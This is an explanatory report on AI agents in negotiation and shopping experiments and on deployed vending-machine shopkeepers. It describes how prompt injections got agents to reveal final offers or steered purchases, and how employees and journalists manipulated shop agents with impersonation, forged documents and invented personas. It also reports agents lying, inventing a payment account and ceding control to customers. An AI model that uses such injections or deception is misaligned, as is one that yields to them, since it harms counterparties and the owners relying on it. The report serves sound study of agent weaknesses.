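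Four of the agents show how the two effects combine. Their scores for warmth and dominance are real, and the other columns give what the organisers' estimates predict for an agent with those scores in the chair negotiation. (The published estimates are rounded, so the predictions are approximate.)

| Agent | Warmth | Dominance | Deal rate | Claimed per deal | Claimed per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
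| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | 79% | $40 | $30 |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | 75% | $35 | $26 |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | 60% | $43 | $25 |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | 53% | $35 | $19 |

The Art of the Deal, an agent prompted to lie and threaten, got the most per deal but lost so many deals that it ended up level with Mr. Nice Guy, which constantly thanked its opponents. In one negotiation, it demanded $140 for a chair that the buyer could get for $120 at a shop, and the buyer left. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it in the same way. Therapist 2.0 was prompted to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get a better price, which made it both friendly and relentless.

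In one sale, Therapist 2.0 opened at $150, praised the buyer's taste, asked about the living room where the chair would go, and came down in small steps to $126, with a small cushion included. The buyer accepted, although a similar chair cost $120 at the shop, and so made a loss by the measure used here. The sale also shows a flaw in the scoring. The cushion was imaginary, so an agent could promise any number of extras for free that a real owner would have to supply.

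Warmer agents tended to score higher, and their opponents tended to gain even more. In the rental negotiation, an agent that was 50 points warmer tended to score 228 more points, while an agent whose opponent was 50 points warmer tended to score 325 more. The same was true in the other three scenarios.

### How much the style results can bear

Entrants chose their own prompts, so the link between style and result is a correlation. People who write warm prompts may also write longer or clearer ones, or know more about negotiating. The organisers deliberately kept their equation simple and didn't adjust for the entrants' experience. A direct test would be to rewrite one prompt to be warmer or colder, leave everything else unchanged, and run each version against the same opponents.

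The 180,000 negotiations also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the final round compared only 197 prompts. The organisers allowed for this when calculating significance. Warmth and dominance together explained at most 1% of the variation in agents' earnings between negotiations.

Negotiations also ended in a deal more often when agents were positive, expressed thanks and asked questions, and warm agents did all three more often. Long conversations tended to end in impasse, and dominant agents' conversations ran about two messages longer for every 50 points of dominance. But the length may be a result of disagreement rather than a cause of impasse, since agents that can't agree keep talking until one gives up.

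Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best, Dylan Walsh reported in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for the business school. The 157 entrants whom the organisers could follow from the preliminary round to the final wrote less warm and more dominant prompts after seeing the first results. The deal rate fell from 75% for the table in the preliminary round to 68% for the chair in the final. The organisers attributed lower deal rates in the final to more complicated scenarios, but the chair was as simple as the table, with only a price to settle. Colder prompts may have contributed, though the two scenarios could also have differed in other ways.

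Warmth might also matter less outside the competition. Curhan told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side treats it badly. The agents in the competition knew they had decent alternatives, so they could easily leave a rude opponent. A supplier that depends on one large customer is in a weaker position. But the agents met only once per role in each scenario and had no memory of earlier encounters, so a reputation for warmth or ruthlessness couldn't affect later negotiations.

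### The agent that asked for its opponents' final offers

Taivo Pungas, who built Inject+Voss, is chief information officer at Pactum, which sells negotiation software. He described how he developed Inject+Voss in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, on Pactum's website. Pactum benefits if readers conclude that an ordinary language model is unsafe to negotiate with. But the organisers published part of his prompt and an example of it in use, and both match his account of the tactic.

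The agent first gets an offer from the other side that covers every term. It then sends a prompt injection, a fixed message asking the other side to list its offers, including the best one it would make if everything else failed. The message falsely claims that the sender won't be able to read the answer. A person would see through this at once, since the reply goes to the opponent, but many of the GPT-4o-mini agents filled in the list.

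In the organisers' example, Inject+Voss is selling the chair and the buyer has offered $100. When Inject+Voss asks for its offers, the buyer lists $100, then $110, then $120, which is the shop's price. Inject+Voss accepts $120, taking the whole $80 of surplus with only two messages.

If the trick fails, or the other side goes back to worse terms, the agent asks how it could possibly do what the other side wants. Chris Voss, a negotiation expert, recommends this question in *Never Split the Difference*, his manual for human negotiators. It rejects the offer without naming a new price and leaves the other side to solve the problem, often by improving its own terms. Inject+Voss also does not accept an ordinary offer until the other side has repeated it unchanged several times.

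Pungas noticed that once an agent had written down what it would accept, it tended to honour that, which he attributes to a kind of self-consistency in language models. This makes the injection more useful than a leak alone, because the other agent tends to stick to the terms it reveals. He also noticed that many negotiations failed because the two sides never discussed some of the terms, so his agent asks about all of them at the start.

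The message probably worked partly because of how the platform passed it on. According to Pungas, the system delivered each opponent's message to the agent in the same form as a message from a user, with a label for the role. An opponent's request therefore arrived in the place where the model expects requests it should fulfil. Entrants couldn't see this arrangement, and Pungas learned about it only later. A platform that marked the opponent's words as untrusted text might have made the trick harder, although the competition didn't test this. (Sellers can use similar messages against agents that shop on a customer's behalf.)

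Pungas reports that he won first place for most value claimed with Inject+Voss, but the organisers' appendix ranks the agent second on that measure. Different ways of combining the rounds or scenarios could explain the difference. The agent was in the bottom 12% of all entries for opponents' satisfaction. Satisfaction depended mainly on whether the talks succeeded, so the low rating suggests that many of its negotiations collapsed, perhaps because it was so slow to accept an ordinary offer. That rating kept it from the top of the organisers' overall ranking, which counted both measures.

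### Practice or a weakness that any opponent could use?

Pungas found the injection by trial and error, using only a text box for prompts. At first, he struggled to make his own agent send his message word for word. His agent was therefore partly a product of test runs on GPT-4o-mini. The model's low randomness must have helped, because a trick that worked in the sandbox would usually work again.

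His other attempts suggest that the weakness was broad and didn't depend on one carefully tuned message. He could often get an agent to reveal roughly how far it would go by pretending to have lost his notes and asking it to remind him of its offers. Like the plain question about budgets that Zhu and colleagues' weaker buyers answered, this lie had no technical content. He also succeeded by proposing gradually worse terms while adding absurd extras, such as bags of crisps or a wedding invitation, until the agent reached its minimum. Agents didn't believe him when he claimed that they had already offered a good price, and he couldn't influence them by triggering habits from their safety training.

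The injection still worked in the final round, where opponents had 196 different prompts that Pungas had not practised against. Other people, some of them experienced negotiators, wrote those prompts, which evidently didn't protect most agents. Someone who rehearsed on the bare model could therefore expect much of the benefit without knowing an owner's private instructions. The competition doesn't show whether the same message would work on another company's model or a newer one from OpenAI, because all the agents used the same model and platform.

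He proposes letting the language model handle the wording while ordinary software does the arithmetic, checks the limits and decides what counts as an agreement. Pactum has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice fits Xia and colleagues' finding that buyers did far better when a fixed rule chose their offers. Dividing the work this way would stop an agent from paying $126 for a chair worth $120 to it. It would not by itself stop the agent from revealing its $120 limit, which can happen in a sentence that contains no offer. To prevent that, an owner would have to keep the limit out of the language model's instructions and give it only to the software.

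### The winner's written plan

NegoMate won by preparing at length before it bargained. Its prompt made it analyze its goals in order of importance, what each term was worth, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It then had to write a short strategy with an opening, a plan for concessions and a bottom line. This technique, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The prompt also included measures to hide the analysis from the opponent.

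NegoMate earned the most points in the contract negotiations, and came second for leaving opponents satisfied and third for creating value. In one chair sale, it set a floor of $100, although its alternative was worth $40, and the chair sold for exactly $100. With the higher floor, it avoided the habit of treating its limit as a target. Its prompt also told it never to name the first price, which goes against the evidence that a high opening offer helps. But its best results came in the contracts, where working out which terms to trade probably mattered more than the opening price.

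Preparing in this way does not require knowing the opponent's model, so the competition's overall winner did not depend on a trick against GPT-4o-mini. Its advantage may still be smaller with newer models. GPT-4o-mini answers immediately unless told to reason first, whereas many newer models reason at length without being asked, so a prompt that supplies a plan would add less to them.

*PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, provides some support for this. It tested a different kind of help, extra structure around the model meant to make it consider both sides' intentions. This greatly improved mid-range and weaker models but had diminishing returns for the strongest. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. These results measure how well agents bargain, not whether a newer model would reveal its final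 offer when an opponent asks for it in the right words.

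## How can sellers steer buying agents in simulated marketplaces?

Agents in the MIT competition negotiated with one opponent at a time and could not switch to a rival seller partway through. A shopping agent usually has many sellers to choose from, so a seller can win the sale before any haggling begins by replying quickly, getting a good place on the page or writing a more persuasive description. In 2025, researchers tested such tactics in a simulated market at Microsoft and in a mock online shop.

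### A market with 300 businesses

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave every customer and every business its own agent. At the start, a customer's agent has no information about which businesses have what the customer wants or what they charge, and a business's agent isn't given the customer's budget or preferences.

The customer's agent first searches for businesses and receives their names and descriptions. It then messages the ones that look promising to ask about items, prices and amenities. A business's agent can answer in ordinary text or send an order proposal, a formal offer that lists items, quantities and prices. To buy, the customer's agent sends a payment that names the proposal it accepts. It can ask for a better price, but only businesses can make formal offers.

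The researchers invented 100 customers and 300 businesses for the larger version of the market, and 33 customers and 99 businesses for a smaller one. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one scenario and home-improvement contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities. One customer, for example, asked for a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

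A customer's gain from a purchase is

V × F − P,

where V is what the customer's request is worth, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music gains $12. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant without music loses $9, which makes the purchase a loss-making deal even though the price was low. Adding up all the customers' gains gives consumer welfare, the main measure of how well the agents shopped.

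The researchers compared the agents with simple rules. One picked a restaurant at random among those that served the right items, and another picked the cheapest of these. Both ignored amenities. The leading commercial models beat both rules when they had to write their own search queries and read through pages of ten results. When the system gave them the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. These agents could therefore find out what they needed from a few suitable businesses, but they had more trouble when the list was long.

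### More choice, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Microsoft's November 2025 post, also called *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate welfare totals for the market with 100 customers, where the best possible total was about 2,200:

| Base model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
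| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

The post's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall that the paper reports. V is in dollars, so the average customer of a Claude Sonnet 4 agent gained about $18 when the agent was shown three results and $6 when it was shown a hundred. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with its usual settings.

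Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, contacted more than a hundred, but its customers still lost about a fifth of their gains. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted, then stopped looking too soon.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that writing to many unsuitable businesses fills an agent's working memory with irrelevant conversations and makes the first offers it receives more likely to be poor. Poor first offers matter because agents rarely waited to compare offers.

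### Replying first

To see how much speed was worth, the researchers recorded whether agents accepted the first, second or third proposal that reached them. Microsoft's post gives these rates for one of the scenarios:

| Base model | Took the first (%) | Took the second (%) | Took the third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
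| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gives sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold difference.

The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 purchases. With so few purchases, the size of the first offer's advantage is imprecise. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 14 purchases from the first business and one from the third, a single purchase going the other way would cut the advantage from 14 times to 6.5. The preference for the first offer is much more certain. An agent that chose at random would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of taking the first offer at least 12 times out of 15.

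Taking the first offer hurts the customer only if a later one is better. If three equally suitable restaurants reply in turn, charging $12, $10 and $9, an agent that takes the first offer pays $3 too much. Zhu and colleagues' buyers with large budgets behaved similarly. A restaurant that knew agents did this could invest in a faster agent and keep its price at $12, and Bansal and colleagues expect this kind of race for speed.

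Sellers can exploit a general weakness in buying agents by replying first. This worked on models from four developers, and a seller needs no practice to reply quickly.

Search order mattered less in this market. When the results listed three identical businesses, the commercial models chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, chose the third business 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors, compared with 33.3% for a random choice. But this test included only a handful of purchases, so it could reveal only a strong preference. In the mock shop, which had far more trials, position affected commercial models' choices too.

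### False claims and planted instructions

Businesses wrote the descriptions shown in search results, so a dishonest business could use its description to influence customers' agents. Bansal and colleagues compared an honest description with five manipulative ones. One claimed awards and certificates the business didn't have, another invented reviews and a large number of satisfied customers, and a third warned of health or financial risks at competitors. The last two were prompt injections. The milder one told agents to choose the business, and the stronger one posed as an emergency alert and accused named rivals of serious wrongdoing.

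| Base model | Invented awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No real effect | No real effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger one partly worked |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | The attacker got all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Invented awards and reviews worked | The attacker got all the payments |
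| Qwen3-4B | Invented awards and reviews worked | The attacker got all the payments |

Microsoft's post says Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, but the post's chart and the paper both list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is probably correct. The strong injection cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average number of payments to honest restaurants to about 1.6 out of a possible 3. The paper includes GPT-4o among the models that invented claims could influence, while the post mentions only the two small open models.

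Qwen3-14B is missing from the table because it hardly ever paid anyone. It ended conversations before paying, and sometimes criticised its own actions while carrying them out. It would have scored as highly resistant on a test that counted only payments to dishonest sellers.

Injection in the MIT competition got agents to reveal their final offers, while here it determined who received the money. A customer's agent may have bought from a business that lied about its competitors, even without overpaying.

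### Does it help to know the customer's model?

Every model read the same descriptions, so a seller that had never dealt with a GPT-4o agent could have copied the text and won all of that agent's purchases. But the same text did not work on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Because the results were so uneven, a seller who knew the customer's base model would know which attack to choose. How useful that is depends on the consequences of a failed attack. In these tests, every model swayed by invented awards was also swayed by planted instructions, so a seller that cared only about sales could have used the strong injection on everyone.

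A real marketplace could search descriptions for planted instructions and expel the sellers that used them, but an invented award looks much like ordinary advertising. If customers' agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a dishonest seller could gain sales from an invented award without taking the greater risk of planting instructions. If they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted dishonest sellers, neither attack would be worth the risk. The seller would do better to reply first, because that model took the first proposal 93% of the time.

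A seller could learn this much by trying each attack once on each model, but it could also revise a description many times against one model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted five fixed texts, but that doesn't show how it would do against a text revised over hundreds of attempts or against people who could keep probing it. Bansal and colleagues' market was also static. Customers' agents had no memory of which businesses had deceived them, so dishonest sellers lost no repeat business.

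### A shop with shuffled shelves

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shop to isolate one step of shopping, choosing a product from a page. The shop contained products from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. An agent received a screenshot of the page and picked one product to buy.

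On every visit, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned badges that marked products as sponsored (the seller had paid for the position), as the shop's "Overall Pick", or as low in stock. Because a badge was no more likely to go to a good product than to a bad one, any difference in sales came from the badge itself.

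The researchers estimated each model's preferences from more than 3,700 visits, using a standard formula for choices among several options. It gives each product on the page a score,

U = position effect + badge effects + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ × rating + β₃ ln(number of reviews) + constant for the product + chance,

and the agent buys the product with the highest score. As in Anthropic's Project Deal analysis, the constant covers whatever else makes a product appealing, such as its brand.

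In this formula, adding β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge adds 1.060, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. A product that sells on 10% of visits (odds of 1 to 9) would then sell on 24.3% (odds of 2.89 to 9). The same badge would raise a 10% product to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sponsored badge would lower it to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. The low-stock warning made little difference or slightly reduced sales.

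Product position had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product on 4.5% of visits when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner produced about half that increase.

### Putting a price on position and badges

The same formula shows how much a seller could raise its price after such a change without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, β₁ is −1.623. If the Overall Pick badge adds 1.060, the seller can multiply its price by a factor k until the higher price cancels the badge:

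1.623 × ln(k) = 1.060, so k = e^(1.060/1.623) = 1.92.

The badge is therefore worth a price rise of 92%. Allouah and colleagues made this calculation for four changes:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the second row to the first | about +100% | about +100% | +17% |
| Overall Pick badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | about +33% | +67% | about +25% |
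| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

The largest figures may be unreliable because the formula assumes that a given percentage price rise always has the same effect, however expensive the product already is, but their ordering is still informative. All three models favored products that the shop itself endorsed, as well as cheaper and better-rated ones, much as human shoppers do. Their sensitivity to price was also close to estimates for people.

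Sellers can't award themselves an Overall Pick badge, but they can often pay for a better position, which comes with a sponsored badge. By the same calculation, the sponsored badge reduces sales about as much as raising the price by 9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 17% with GPT-4.1 and 13% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving from the second row to the first far outweighs that loss with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the badge cancels most of the gain.

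The researchers then replaced the page with a plain text list of the kind a shop might send directly to an agent. Position still affected which products the agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the product at the top of the list, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling agents to ignore position didn't help much on either the page or the list. Telling them to ignore position and put price first made them give more weight to price and less to the Overall Pick badge, but some position bias remained.

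### New versions, new habits

Allouah and colleagues also gave easier tests to several versions of each model. In one test, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. In another, the only difference was that one product had a slightly higher rating. An agent failed if it bought any of the other seven, which a random shopper would do 87.5% of the time.

| Base model | Missed a 1% lower price (%) | Missed a 10% lower price (%) | Missed a rating 0.1 higher (%) |
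|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 32.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 6.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Newer versions were generally much better at spotting a bargain, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product four times as often as the version before it. In some failures the model had not detected the difference, while in others it had but bought a different product anyway, occasionally citing a preference for the "standard" price.

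Position bias didn't fade in the same way. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched which of the two rows it favoured, and model updates could shift large shares of sales between products although nothing in the shop had changed. A seller that had learned which spot a model preferred might have to learn it again after the next release. The Overall Pick badge had a much more dependable effect, since all three models that the researchers studied in detail responded strongly to it.

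In a later poster, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues added three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and reported the same general pattern. Position effects differed between models, sponsored badges lowered sales, and the shop's endorsement raised them.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) tested the effect of position on a larger scale, comparing 7,000 shopping sessions run with five language models to data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did. They were less likely to inspect products further down the list, as people are, but the effect was weaker. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle. Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text, which researchers call the lost-in-the-middle effect. This may also help explain why agents in Microsoft's market did worse with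 a hundred results than with three.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Microsoft's market with models released in 2026, so the figures for first proposals and manipulative descriptions come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest of these, resisted manipulation best but was no better than GPT-OSS-20B at waiting for a second offer, so newer models may still tend to accept the first one.

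### Rewriting the product description

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by changing only its product description. They sent a buying agent to the shop 200 times for each category and recorded how often it bought each product. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once, and asked a second language model, acting for the seller, to improve the product's description. They gave this model the page, the product's features and every product's share of sales, but didn't allow it to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The buying agent then repeated the 200 visits, with the products shuffled in the same way as before.

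On average, the rewritten product's share of sales rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages hide very uneven results. With eight categories and three buyers, there were 24 cases, and in 75% of them the rewrite made no statistically significant difference. The other 25%, or six cases, had large gains:

| Buyer | Product | Gain in share of sales (percentage points) |
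|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone cover | +23.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad | +21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Office lamp | +16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper | +15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | iPhone cover | +9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Toothpaste | +9.0 |

The other 18 cases gained about half a point on average. Chance alone would make about one of the 24 cases look significant, so most of the six gains are probably real. Still, a single rewrite would typically gain a seller little or nothing, with a small chance of a very large gain.

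It is doubtful whether the buyers in these cases were exploited. The rewritten description could not invent features, so it may have included true, useful information that the old one left out, and the customer may have ended up with a better product. The researchers measured sales, which show what the seller gained but not whether the customer lost anything.

The seller's model had data on what each buyer had chosen over 200 visits, and each rewrite was tested on the same buyer whose choices had informed it. In the earlier notation, the researchers measured V(sA, A) − V(s0, A), the total gain from adapting to buyer A. The gains therefore don't show how a rewrite would have done with a different buyer. The iPhone cover gained with two buyers, but the seller's model wrote a new description for each of them.

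### Product text tuned on one model and read by another

Several studies have optimised product text automatically by trying many versions against a known model and keeping whatever raised the product's ranking. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), a fictional coffee machine became much more likely to be the top recommendation after researchers added optimised text to its product page, even though the list included cheaper machines. The researchers worked only with open models such as Llama-2, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, but noted that text produced by similar methods had also affected closed models such as GPT-4.

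Early evidence suggested that product text tuned to steer one model would have little effect on a different one. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024) tuned product text against one recommendation system and tested it on two others. The text transferred between the two systems built on Llama, but not between these and the third, which used a different base model. If that held in general, a buying agent's owner could avoid this kind of steering by switching base models.

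Later results are less reassuring for owners. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tuned descriptions of home and kitchen products on GPT-4o, then used them unchanged on Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Part of the effect on rankings carried over to all three. A method that optimised a string of text lost only a little of its effect, while two others, based on reasoning and on reviews, lost more but still worked fairly well.

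The two results may differ because the experiments used different models. The systems that shared no weakness in 2024 included one built on Longformer, a much older kind of model, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3 are all large commercial chat models with broadly similar training. The methods also differed, and a description that gives a plausible reason to buy might persuade many models, while a carefully altered phrase might affect only one.

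Measuring the model-specific gain on Claude 4, for example, would require comparing text tuned on GPT-4o with text tuned on Claude 4 itself. A seller that knows which model its customers use may not need carry-over between models. In the 2026 experiments, tuning a product's text for any of the four models took about three to five rounds of revision and cost between one and six cents. At that price, a seller could prepare a version for each popular model, and carry-over would matter mostly when the seller can't tell which model is reading the page.

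## What happened when people could keep probing an agent that sold real goods?

In Microsoft's simulated market, a dishonest seller had one fixed description to sway every customer's agent. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, put Claude in charge of small shops that sold real snacks for real money. Customers could message Claude whenever they liked, which gave them much longer to try to influence it.

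### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices and decided when to reorder. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The same staff played the wholesalers, which the agent didn't know.

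The customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to the agent on Slack and immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it gave in much more easily on price. Employees persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to get their own quotes lowered. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

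One employee asked the agent why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. If a snack costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, the discount brings the price down to $2.25, and the shop loses 15 cents on almost every sale. The agent agreed that the employee had an excellent point and said it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Customers caused only some of the losses. The agent did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and for a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop's total loss therefore overstates how much customers gained.

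### Learning on the live agent

In most laboratory negotiations, the two sides start fresh each time and stop after a set number of rounds. The shop's agent dealt with the same people for weeks and kept notes. Customers tried tactics on the agent itself, apparently without rehearsing offline, and when something worked, colleagues copied it.

Repeatedly probing a live agent is a third way to gain an advantage, between rehearsing offline and using a tactic that works the first time. It is slower than rehearsal because each attempt takes a real conversation, which the owner can read. But it let customers practise on the actual agent, including its notes and the software around it.

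Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a flaw that users found in its deployed sales agent. The company had seven machines in the offices of AI and related firms, with more than 500 users, and on most days each site saw several attempts to trick the agent. The software gave the agent people's Slack names but nothing else that could identify them. Some users noticed, copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded the agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to place the final order, so the sale didn't go through. Changing the base model would not have fixed the flaw, because the agent would still have had no way to tell the two profiles apart.

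In another case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1. One customer didn't want anything in stock, so the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these credits. After he corrected an arithmetic error that favoured the agent, it sold him $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let him pay out of the credit itself. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, but credit costs a shop money only when somebody spends it. The agent also later cancelled the happy-hour orders, after someone asked whether they made financial sense.

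The second customer didn't need to understand language models, because he had just watched the offer work for someone else. An earlier customer had also changed the agent's behavior by asking it to include scores for trust and business in every message, and it then seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. One customer's success could make the agent easier for the next to exploit, whereas practicing offline doesn't change the agent a person will later face.

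Andon Labs used six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and found that all its agents were too eager to please. They gave discounts after explicit instructions not to, and none made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Reminding an agent of its profit goal often corrected its behavior for a while.

### A newer model and a supervising agent

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers events up to December. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent got software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare.

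Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and the shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved 89% of requests for lenient treatment, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

The fall in discounts alone doesn't show that the shop was better off. Suppose a shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10. Cutting the discounts to 20 would save $160, but tripling the refunds would cost another $200. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same base model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic gives more credit to the rule that the agent must check its figures before quoting.

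The customers had changed as well. According to Anthropic, its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people were asking for them. Anthropic also kept changing the set-up and had no unchanged shop running alongside for comparison. The improvement is real, but nobody can say how much of it came from the newer model, the new tools, the supervisor or the change in customers' behaviour.

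The newer tricks often concerned who had authority over the agent. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the agent accepted the claim. The same employee then suggested "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed the first name. The agent announced that Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and Anthropic had to take back control. Knowing what every item had cost did not help the agent decide whose orders to follow.

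### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal when its own staff were finding fewer new faults. Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three weeks that began in mid-November. The first version of the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a starting balance of $1,000.

The agent was strict when only a handful of people were in its Slack channel. It objected to selling cigarettes and underwear, and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took more than 140 messages to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it set every price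 to zero. Around the same time it bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

The account ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The loss in the headline is only hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation. Stern had to approve each purchase at this stage, so she presumably let the PlayStation through. A human check had stopped the $5 laptops at Andon Labs, but such a check offers little protection when the person doing it is curious to see what happens.

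This agent would have done well in a short test because of its refusals in the first days. Why it later gave in is less certain. The journalists may have learned which stories worked, or the agent's resistance may have weakened over time. Anthropic and Andon Labs favour the second explanation, suggesting that conversation filled its context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, until the agent lost track of its goals.

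The two explanations call for different defences. If the agent wore down, regularly restarting it with a clean memory would help. If the customers learned, they would beat the restarted agent sooner than they beat the first one. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by pairing experienced customers with a fresh agent and new customers with one that had been running for weeks. Neither the newspaper nor Anthropic tried this.

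After a week, the newsroom got the second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, had the supervising agent and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while the shopkeeper refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a document stating that the business existed to bring fun to the newspaper's employees, along with forged minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making. The shopkeeper told its supervisor that this looked like fraud. The supervisor asked for confirmation from a named board member and said that it would keep its authority until then. After more discussion between the two agents, the supervisor accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

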